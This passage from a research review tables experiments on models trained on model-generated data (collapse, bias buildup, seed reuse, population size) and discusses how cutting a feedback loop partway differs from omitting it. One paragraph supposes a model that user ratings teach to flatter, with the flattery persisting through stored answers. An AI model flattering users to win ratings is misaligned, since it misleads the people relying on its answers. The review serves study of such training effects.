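| Roe and colleagues, imitation of answers or documents | 20 or more in some settings | Mostly 1 per setting, 10 in repeated settings | Seeds and amount of data | Data can carry a trait for 20 rounds, and growth depends on the setting |
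| Roe and colleagues, preference training | 4 or more | Many settings | Weights kept or restarted | Growth usually needs weights that carry over |
| Kovač and colleagues, share of synthetic text | 20 | 5 seeds | Share fixed at the start, including zero | Model-written text can cause deterioration, depending on the data |
| Kovač and colleagues, clusters | 20 | 1,600 over 800 datasets | Two shares of synthetic text | Some properties of human text predict larger losses |
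| Taori and Hashimoto | Up to 90 | 3 seeds per setting | Share of labels from models | Bias can build up through data alone |
| Liu and Han | 3, sometimes 8 | Mostly 1 per setting | How the sampler sets its seeds | Reusing one seed can cause collapse |
| Zhang, children's stories | 8 or more | 5 | Synthetic share lowered during training | Less synthetic text prevents collapse |
| Hodel and West | 10, or 20 in an extension | Each population counts once | Number of models, share of real text | The best population size depends on run length |
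| Vallinder and Hughes | 10 | 5 per model, 10 more for Claude | Rules of the game | Populations of one model can end up at different levels |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 25 | 10 per condition | Selection removed from the start | Selection changes behaviour beyond the effect of rewriting |

No published experiment seems to cut an established training loop in several independent chains and later restore it. One may exist under another name, since terms for such loops vary by field. OpenAI intervened partway through when it tried to remove the goblins, but it had no comparison line of models. Qiu and colleagues only observed what happened when a website changed models.

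Leaving a loop out from the start tests whether it creates a behaviour, while cutting it later tests whether it still maintains that behaviour. Suppose that user ratings teach a model to flatter, and that developers then store thousands of its answers and reuse them in every round of training. A chain that never had the ratings won't flatter. But if researchers remove the ratings after the developers have stored the answers, the flattery may continue because the model still trains on them.

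Evidence about recovery is equally limited. Zhang's longer repair substantially restored even the late copies from a collapsing chain, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery as "nearly impossible" once a model has collapsed. Zhang's result comes from a single chain, so we can't tell from it how often such a repair would succeed.
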